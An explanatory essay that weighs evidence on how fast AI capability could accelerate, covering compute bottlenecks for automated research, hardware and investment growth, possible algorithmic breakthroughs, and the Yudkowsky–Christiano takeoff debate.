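Better judgement could also raise the share of experiments that succeed. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, a researcher who could always pick that one in advance would find ten times as many improvements with the same chips. However, the laboratory could make this gain only once, and success rates would fall again as ideas became harder to find.

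Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at these choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill separately from programming. One AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, another writes and runs the code, and they share 40 hours of computation on one chip. Beating people at individual decisions doesn't show that AI could cut the compute needed for a whole research programme by a factor of ten or a hundred.

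Automated engineers could also rewrite the programs that run experiments and stop failing experiments early. Stopping the hopeless half of all experiments after a tenth of their usual length would cut total computation by 45%, so the same chips could run about 1.8 times as many. The gains from stopping experiments early and from keeping chips busier are both limited, but these savings multiply, so several together could produce a large speedup before running out.

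Smaller experiments, better choices and more efficient code could together plausibly make progress many times faster for a while. It is much less clear that they could keep progress accelerating, because each has a limit that extra labour can't remove.

### Why Davidson expects a high ceiling

Davidson gives other reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing. Most of these estimates cover a year or so, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. But they would have to test new ways of working to see which succeed, and some of those tests would need chips.

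Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of more workers, whereas the software loop would produce more capable and faster ones. In a survey mentioned in Forethought's note, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speedup. If that guess is right, the speedup would reach the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate without any extra chips.

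One reader made a similar argument in the comments on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The reader thought this company's progress might be ten times slower. If so, it would be strange for extra speed and ability to stop helping just above the level of today's researchers.

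Davidson found this persuasive but not decisive. A company held back by slow researchers would have little use for more chips, yet real AI researchers keep asking for them. Companies also pay very high salaries for the best researchers, which suggests that both inputs are scarce now. Labour might therefore matter a lot up to roughly today's level and less beyond it, though that would be something of a coincidence.

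The same reader argued that history rules out a low elasticity. Experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while human labour has grown by three or four. If labour and compute were strong complements, the shortage of labour should have stopped progress, and companies should now spend a falling share of their budgets on compute. Another reader objected that the relative price of compute had also changed greatly, so the quantities alone can't establish the elasticity. Davidson accepted that the history counts against the simple formula. It counts less against the version based on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments has changed far less.

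Some progress might not need large experiments. Developers can improve the software around a model or collect better data from its use, and a laboratory could concentrate on whichever method needed the fewest chips. Davidson also describes an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which automated researchers do an experiment's calculations in their heads. He presents it only as proof that labour can replace compute in principle. In practice, the automated researchers would run on the same chips, and doing the calculations this way would use far more computation than running the experiment.

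Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate depends largely on his judgement, after talking to AI researchers, that a ceiling below a tenfold speedup is implausible and one below thirtyfold is somewhat implausible.

Forethought's note says that differences within this range matter little early in an explosion. The formula only partly supports this. With a thousand times as much labour, progress is about 32 times faster at an elasticity of 1 and about 10 times faster at 0.83. Both are large speedups, but at the slower pace researchers would fall behind the increasing difficulty of the problems much sooner.

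Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the fifteenfold yearly growth in the earlier example, that gain would take a little over four years. The 100,000-fold threshold is demanding, so a fast takeoff could also happen with a smaller gain.

Experiments also take time, even when chips are plentiful. If each one depends on the result of the last and takes a week, adding researchers can't raise the total above 52 a year. Davidson expects this delay to matter somewhat, but he thinks researchers could make experiments faster and more informative.

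### A separate limit on training

A laboratory could solve the problem of testing ideas and still lack the chips to benefit from them. If the best new methods pay off only in very large training runs, a company with fixed training compute can't use them fully. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = training compute × (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller)

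Suppose training compute is 100. Raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If training compute then doubles to 200, capability rises to 40,000. Unused discoveries would accumulate as an overhang until new hardware arrived.

A company could postpone this limit by moving chips from experiments to training. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a similar company could make its largest run up to roughly ten times larger. It could do this only once, and a run of the full size would leave no chips for experiments until it finished.

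Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to the argument. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept increasing the scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as many at universities already do. Nobody knows how productive that search would be with thousands of times as much labour.

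Progress at a fixed scale gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Gundlach estimated it at about 1.6-fold a year from the NanoGPT speedrun. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that automation would initially make software progress eight times faster. If that speedup lasted a year, efficiency would grow

1.6⁸ ≈ 43-fold

which is about 1.4 years of progress at fifteenfold a year. Starting from the usual threefold rate of algorithmic progress, the same speedup would produce 3⁸ ≈ 6,600-fold, or about 3.2 years. The speedrun covers only part of what developers do, so its rate may be too low for a whole company. Still, the calculation suggests that dependence on scale could turn a fast takeoff into a modest acceleration.

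### Experiments that could settle the matter

A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing how much each team improves a model. Whitfill and Wu planned such trials. Cunningham and colleagues note that they would be expensive and suggest using AI agents instead of human researchers. Using agents would also make it practical to vary labour widely. This matters because the predicted speedups from doubling labour run only from 1.33 to 1.46, so a trial that only doubled it would reveal almost nothing about the elasticity.

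A laboratory could test this by giving some teams 100 times as many agents of the same ability but no extra chips for experiments. If those teams progress 10 to 30 times faster, a compute shortage would do little to slow the software loop in its early stages. A speedup of only two to four times would mean the shortage is a serious constraint. The test should also give some teams more capable agents instead of more agents, because Davidson expects greater ability to overcome the shortage better than greater numbers.

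Scaling experiments could test whether AI research needs large trials. Researchers would take improvements found in small training runs and try them in runs 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger. If the best small-scale ideas usually remained the best at the largest size, companies could do most of their research with little compute. If the ranking kept changing, they would need near-frontier experiments, and the limit on final training runs would probably be serious as well. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

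It would also help to know how much software progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han began to measure with small models. A company can improve its data partly by filtering text and writing new problems, and this work may need fewer large experiments than designing a new network.

The closest studies from 2026 test how AI agents use compute, but they don't randomly vary labour and compute together. *Scientist World* (2026) gave AI models ten research problems that needed relatively little compute, with the same compute budget for every attempt. The models beat the published method in 84% of attempts when they started from its code and in 74% when they had to design their own. The compute hours they used explained almost none of the variation in their scores. This suggests compute wasn't the main limit on those problems, but we would least expect a shortage of compute on problems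 chosen because they need little of it.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a clearer connection. When the same AI agent and model repeated a task, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But the agents decided how much to use, and an agent whose search was going well may have continued for longer. *RSIGym* (2026) offers a way to avoid this problem. It gives an AI researcher a fixed total budget for generating data, training models and testing them, and experimenters can change that budget while keeping everything else the same.

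In METR's speedrun test, where chips were plentiful, the agents' gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. A lack of good ideas seems to have limited those agents on that task.

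## Could more hardware bring a fast takeoff without the software loop?

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, though arguments about the software loop usually hold the number of chips fixed. Companies can speed up AI by buying more chips or by using the chips they have differently. Later, AI might design better chips and run the factories that make them.

### Buying more chips

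Since 2020, developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computation accounts for most of the difference.

Growth like this makes progress fast without making it accelerate. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each fivefold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. A developer that multiplies its compute by five every year therefore gains capability at a constant rate. To accelerate, it would have to raise the multiplier, say from five one year to ten the next.

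A fast takeoff would need an enormous multiplier. Suppose algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, so that effective compute normally grows fifteenfold. Three years of progress in one would require growth of 15³, or 3,375-fold. Training compute would then have to grow by a factor of

3,375 / 3 = 1,125

in a single year, instead of the usual five. The supply of chips comes nowhere near this. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest data centre owners have raised their investment by about 70% a year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports, and each dollar buys about 49% more performance than a year earlier:

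1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant.

The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, and by the end of 2025 it equalled about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. This was only 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power. If two companies that together held a fifth of the total quadrupled their computing power every year while the total tripled, they would hold about 80% of it within five years.

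After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep computing power growing fourfold a year with chips improving at today's rate, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would need about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

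A single project could still get a sudden boost by taking over chips that others use. The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Around 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Suppose one project got all of them and ran them for three months, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second:

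16 million × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ operations

This run would be 100 times larger than Grok 4's. At a growth rate of fifteenfold a year, it would deliver about 1.7 years of progress in three months. That is a real jump, but it could happen only once. The chips also belong to many companies and are spread across many data centres, so no developer could approach this limit soon.

### Power, memory and money

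Construction times also make a surge in computing power unlikely. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in a data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for electrical power capacity has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more calculation per watt.

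A gigawatt-scale site, which uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in 2028 must already be under construction or planned. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site first, the computing power of the largest site will be doubling only about every 11 months.

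Chips also need fast memory, which comes from a few specialised manufacturers. Supply has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year and had reached 70 million terabytes a second by March 2026. But computing power as a whole is scarce. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and in October Microsoft cut its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined planned investment of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion for 2026. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

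This spending has begun to exceed what some of the companies earn. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If that covers the same four companies, investment would grow by about 60%, which is very fast but slower than in the latest quarter.

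Borrowing can fill the gap for a while. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders provided for the programme. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Lenders supplied $4.5 billion without that promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But the evidence comes from one company, and one of its two guarantors, Google, is among the companies now spending more than they earn.

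Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power, investment and energy use could all keep growing at their existing rates until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives why these trends might change are shifts in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of research. Most of these would slow AI down. Automated research is the clearest reason to expect a speedup, so even this case for continued scaling relies on something other than spending for an acceleration.

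### Will scaling slow down after 2027?

Toby Ord expects compute to bring less progress from 2027 onwards. Developers used to put most of their extra compute into the initial training on text, but that growth has stalled. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argues that this training scales poorly and that most of its gains come from teaching models to think for longer.

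Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts of mathematics contest scores that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model think longer, using about 100 times more compute to answer, raised its score from around 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from longer thinking. Longer thinking also costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. Ord thinks developers could still increase reinforcement learning perhaps a hundredfold, so he expected only a small slowdown in 2026.

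Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given ability level falls about five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it could cost $500 two years later.

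The reply also points out that the o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In smaller experiments, as compute grew, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as quickly as another. If developers have found a similar gain since o1, the 10,000-fold figure would shrink to about 100-fold.

These objections weaken Ord's estimate, but cheaper access to last year's abilities doesn't by itself make this year's best model better. There is also a separate reason to expect slower scaling around 2027. Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4-fold a year, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better chips and methods appear in the meantime. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training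 compute would fall to about

5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6

unless developers added chips faster. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising in a straight line at about 14 points a year. This doesn't count against Ord, whose forecast was mainly about later years. Neither side in this exchange expects hardware spending to make progress accelerate.

### Using the same chips differently

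A developer can also get more out of the chips it already has. Once training ends, it can use the training cluster to run many copies of the new model, run fewer copies faster, or let each copy think for longer.

To see how many copies one cluster could run, take a training run the size of Grok 4's. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, this comes to

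6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations

so 5 × 10²⁶ operations would train a model with about 2 trillion parameters. If the run takes three months, the cluster performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which requires around 160,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or 4 trillion here. Chips are usually less efficient at this than at training, so suppose the cluster manages only a quarter of its training speed:

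1.6 × 10¹⁹ / (4 × 10¹²) = 4 million tokens per second

At 40 tokens a second each, roughly ten times as fast as people talk, that is 100,000 copies. Working day and night, they could put in as many hours as about 420,000 full-time employees. OpenAI had more than ten times this many chips at the end of 2025, enough for about a million copies. The true number for a given model could easily be several times higher or lower. A mixture-of-experts model would allow more copies because it does less calculation for each token. Long documents would reduce the number because they take up memory.

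Developers also have to trade the speed of each copy against the number of copies, because chips must read the model from memory to write a token. At one byte per parameter, the example model takes up 2 terabytes, so all the world's AI chips together could read it about 35 million times a second in March 2026. If each reading served only one copy, the world could run fewer than 900,000 copies at 40 tokens a second. Developers avoid this limit by having each reading serve many copies at once, but each copy then has to wait for the others. Running a few copies much faster therefore means less total output.

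The number of AI copies can grow faster than the number of chips, because software and memory improve too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The developer could instead spend 100 times as much computation on each answer, which would leave enough for only 1,000 copies. A second hundredfold increase would leave ten. If the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, spending 100 times as much per answer gives access to abilities that would otherwise become affordable two to three years later. But this works only for problems that longer thinking can solve, and Epoch AI notes that models can't do some tasks without further training, however long they think.

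A large supply of copies could change the economy abruptly. If a new model can do a job that the previous one couldn't, its developer can put 100,000 copies to work soon after training ends, without improving the model further. But even a million copies may not help with a job the model can't do. To make AI itself more capable, the copies would have to do research on algorithms or chips, and their progress would depend on how strong the software and hardware loops are.

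### AI that designs and builds chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two hardware loops. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips that existing factories make, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. Davidson and colleagues compare these with the software loop as follows, and stress that the numbers are very rough.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above | Room for growth before physical limits |
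|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The 65% for chip technology is based on its high past returns, about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. Better equipment contributed to these gains along with more thinking, and returns should fall as chips approach physical limits, but they could fall a long way from five and still exceed the threshold of one.

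In chip production, twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new robots and factories in the same time. If the robots also get slightly better at their work, output more than doubles and growth accelerates. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, though in the past new methods have more than made up for shortages.

The limits are harder to estimate. Davidson and colleagues think today's kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold. A millionfold gain would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if solar panels in space captured all the sun's output. For software, they estimate that the first AI able to match top human experts might take 100,000 times more computation to train than a person uses to learn,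 and they guess that after closing that gap, another ten-millionfold gain is possible.

Having more room for improvement doesn't by itself make a loop fast. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, the hundredfold improvement left in today's kind of chip would take about eleven and a half years. If AI made chip research ten times as productive, that improvement would take about 14 months, and performance per dollar would grow about 54-fold a year. If companies could also replace all their chips at once, effective compute would grow about 540-fold in that year instead of fifteenfold, equal to 2.3 years of progress at the usual rate. But factories would need time to make the new chips, so the gain would arrive later and more gradually.

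The production loop would start even more slowly. The AI computing power sold each quarter already doubles every nine months, helped by money, workers and machines from the rest of the economy. An automated chip industry that took two years to double its own size would grow more slowly than that, so it would need much faster ways of building factories before it sped up growth. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, so physics doesn't rule out very fast reproduction of things that compute. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows how to manufacture chips that way.

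Davidson and colleagues find three scenarios fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, so growth starts at about the 2020–2024 pace and becomes extremely fast only after a long industrial expansion. In the bumpy scenario, the software loop raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten chipmaking delays. Hardware therefore produces a takeoff largely by itself only in the gradual scenario, where the takeoff takes longest to begin.

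### How hardware and software growth combine

Software gains multiply the value of every chip, so a hardware takeoff would rarely involve hardware alone. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled this by dividing the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

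The growth rates of the three factors add together. Davidson's estimate of three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to all of it depends on how much effective compute separates those two levels. He guessed 10,000-fold, but thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible. One clue was that GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson thought two more steps of that size might be enough. Another was that people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Extrapolating this relationship very far gave a gap of only about a hundredfold.

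If people did all the research, a simple calculation gave a takeoff of eight years and a more careful one gave twelve. Letting AI take over more and more work in software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy shortened the twelve years to five. When Davidson varied all the inputs at random, the median takeoff fell to about three years, and in a tenth of the simulations takeoff took less than ten months.

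Those very short takeoffs came mostly from spending, though early automation of AI research also contributed. The gap was small, and developers had plenty of room to put more of the world's chips into one training run. In 2023, Davidson thought the share of the world's computing power in the largest run could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold. By the rough calculation above, it could grow only about a hundredfold at the end of 2025. Developers have used up much of the room that once made a sudden takeoff from spending alone plausible.

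The model also shows why hardware can respond slowly to increased research spending, despite high returns. Computation per dollar rose five times as fast as cumulative research spending, while the ratio for software was 1.25. But the cumulative total includes decades of past work, so new spending changes its growth rate slowly. If annual hardware research spending went from growing at 5% a year to 17%, the total would take about eight years to start growing at 10%. A huge supply of automated researchers would shorten this delay, until they ran short of laboratories and machines. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

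Some of the model's inputs now look far too low. It assumed that worldwide spending on AI chips would double about every three years and that algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every two and a half years, but both have recently grown much faster. The model is still informative about how much each route contributes. In the model, spending and partial automation bring AI to human level. After that, most of the progress comes from software research, because automated researchers multiply the effort going into it more than tenfold.

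### Automating ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think this picture overstates the role of automated research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. American labour productivity has grown by 1.9% a year since 1988, and they estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that. Additional machines and buildings contributed about half. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

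If AI could do most jobs, the economy could reinvest its much larger output in more machines, chips and power plants. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion" and think it could eventually make growth ten or more times faster than today. They expect AI to gain the ability to do most jobs mainly through larger computing infrastructure, with research on algorithms contributing less.

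They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work. They examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The other eight required work such as handling tissue samples, operating instruments or directing long studies. An AI able to do all of that could already do many simpler jobs.

This argument is much weaker for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. Researchers are also very expensive, and one good idea can make up for many failed attempts, so an unreliable AI researcher may be useful long before an unreliable surgeon is. So companies have good reasons to automate this work early, even if they earn most of their money elsewhere. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently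 been doubling about every month. Commercial use has also grown very quickly, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Companies seem to be automating their own research while also selling AI for other work.

Another problem with the productivity figures is that they measure what has made the American economy grow, whereas takeoff speed depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable. A laboratory could make several years' worth of AI progress in one year and barely affect national output until businesses used the new systems.

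Erdil and Barnett's best argument against the software loop is the shortage of compute for experiments. They note that, of the fields they compared, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far better researchers could make up for a shortage of them. If Erdil and Barnett are right, automated researchers would soon need many more chips, and AI would have to spread through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers to provide them.

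This would make hardware a more important route, but not a quick one. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate jobs over several years or even decades, with disruption that most people would notice well before growth became explosive.

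## Could one discovery or threshold cause the jump without self-improvement?

Adding hardware takes years, but developers could use a new learning method immediately on the chips they already have, even if humans did all the research behind it. An ordinary improvement to an existing method could also push a system past a threshold where it becomes far more capable.

### A better way to learn

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes, who studies the brain to make future brain-like AI safe, expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks today's models lack.

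Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly, but it is unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know. People can work out unfamiliar things. Someone who tries a new kind of remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, without anyone first redesigning the person's brain or collecting training data. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained without any grammatical text would not. Byrnes also doubts that language models will ever found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

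Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one general learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in the fairly small human genome, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works.

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could be trained and run on something like one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the method produced anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0–30 more person-years of work, over zero to two calendar years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research drives the takeoff, the same step takes millions of person-years.

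Byrnes expects the last step to be short because a system that doesn't imitate people has to build its understanding from scratch. Whatever could stop it from becoming superhuman would probably have stopped it from becoming useful. Developers could then make it larger, run it faster and copy it. If one copy needed only a graphics card, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 could run at least 16 million copies. In Bostrom's formula, progress would be fast because AI had become easy to improve, without any increase in effort. Self-improvement might follow, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten an already short period.

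The argument depends heavily on Byrnes's estimates of compute and labour, which rest on his own view of what the brain computes. Even if the design is compact, memory and learning on the job might work badly in the first versions and take years to improve. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff would require a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superhuman, and he can't see what that would be. He also expects the many existing papers on the brain to help researchers who get stuck.

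The speed of such a jump depends partly on how much spare compute a company has. One critic estimated that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, would need about 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. A company already using all its chips would need about two to three and a half years to increase its compute that much, at fivefold growth a year. But if the first success needed only a few of its chips, the company could make the same increase in days.

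Byrnes still held most of this view in June 2026, when he added an update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He regretted the word "plateau", because language models might keep getting better at some things, just as chess programs improve with every version without becoming able to do anything else. But he still expects language models to remain bad at certain things that a transformative AI would need to do.

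### How large would the discovery have to be?

New methods as important as the current ones don't appear often. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a rough forecast from the age of the last breakthrough. If T years have passed since then, the chance of another within t years is

t / (t + T)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the forecast treats as 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule uses no information about current research, and its results depend on which past advances count as breakthroughs.

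A breakthrough also doesn't have to produce a jump. The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, reaching 352-fold in the extrapolation to 2023 by Gundlach and colleagues, so most of it arrived gradually as training runs got larger. A company that discovered a similar method now could use it at full scale in its next large run. If training compute also grew fivefold that year and nothing else improved, effective compute would grow

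352 × 5 = 1,760-fold

which is about 2.8 years of progress at the usual fifteenfold a year.

One discovery could therefore give AI nearly three years of progress in one year, without self-improvement. The comparison is generous because it assumes that developers could immediately train enormous models with the new method, which took them years to learn to do with transformers. The burst would also happen only once, and progress would then return to its usual pace unless the new method made further improvements easier to find.

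Byrnes expects language models to help only as ordinary research tools do. If he is wrong and AI agents discover the new method, it could be the most important product of the software loop, and its effects would belong partly to both routes.

### Three days of Go

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind presented in 2017, is the best-known example of a sudden advance that people designed. Earlier versions had learned from human games and used separate networks to choose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network, started with only the rules and trained by playing itself. It was superhuman after three days and became the strongest version yet.

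The program improved its play, but its learning method stayed the same throughout, so this was not self-improvement in the sense of the software loop. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the result therefore showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". In about two years, Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far better than them. The final version was also stronger than earlier ones, despite using none of the human knowledge about the game accumulated over centuries. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence against Hanson, who had expected such knowledge to keep any one project from pulling far ahead.

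Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. But people had taken centuries to learn the game under the same rules, so he didn't think Go's simplicity fully explained how quickly AlphaGo Zero learned. He suggested that anyone who now expected slow progress because the real world is harder to learn should state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

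Practice games of Go are quick and easy to run, and each has a clear result. AlphaGo Zero played millions of them in three days of training. An AI learning to write programs can practise in a similar way, but one learning to run a company can't quickly practise on millions of companies. Later progress towards general ability also relied on human knowledge, because language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

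Another explanation for the speed, which Paul Christiano gave in an exchange about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), is that a large, well-funded team had entered a field where single programmers had done much of the work. He hadn't studied the history in detail, but he guessed that the data would show Go ability rising fairly smoothly with research spending. Fast progress is easier on neglected problems, but he expected the companies approaching human-level AI to have already spent far too much for one newcomer to surprise them.

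### Humans and chimpanzees

The threshold argument relies mainly on human evolution. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* puts it, humans became much more capable only a few million years after they split from chimpanzees, which was very fast compared with what came before. Yudkowsky stressed how widely the new ability applied. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as making stone tools and outwitting other people, but those brains could later design nuclear plants. Chimpanzees have achieved nothing comparable, although they have nearly all the same biological machinery.

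Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because evolution did not select for that ability. A chimpanzee slightly better at engineering would not have left more offspring as a result. Traits that evolution selects for change gradually, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, select directly for usefulness. If general reasoning is very useful, they will build a weak form of it early, even if the system is slow and expensive, and then improve it step by step.

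Yudkowsky accepted that AI might first become general in a weaker form than humans did. But he thought human evolution showed that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a brain already good at a chimpanzee's tasks can make it good at a huge range of others. AI developers could come across a similar change, and their wish for steady progress wouldn't make the resulting jump smaller.

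Christiano's reply removes much of the evolutionary support for a sudden jump. It doesn't establish that AI will improve smoothly, because developers, like evolution, can optimise for the wrong things. A company might select for high test scores and unexpectedly get a more general ability. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* set out to criticise Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

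Whether AI could still make such a jump also depends on what the human threshold was. Hanson suggested that humans made a large one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge through culture. If so, AI may already have much of that gain, because developers train language models on what people have written. If the threshold was instead a better way of thinking, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, AI could still have it ahead.

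### Does a worse version come first?

Christiano argues that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before a very good one. If a company could raise money to train an AI able to take over the world, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would transform the world. The weaker system would already have made a lot of money and changed the economy, so the stronger one would arrive in a world already changing quickly.

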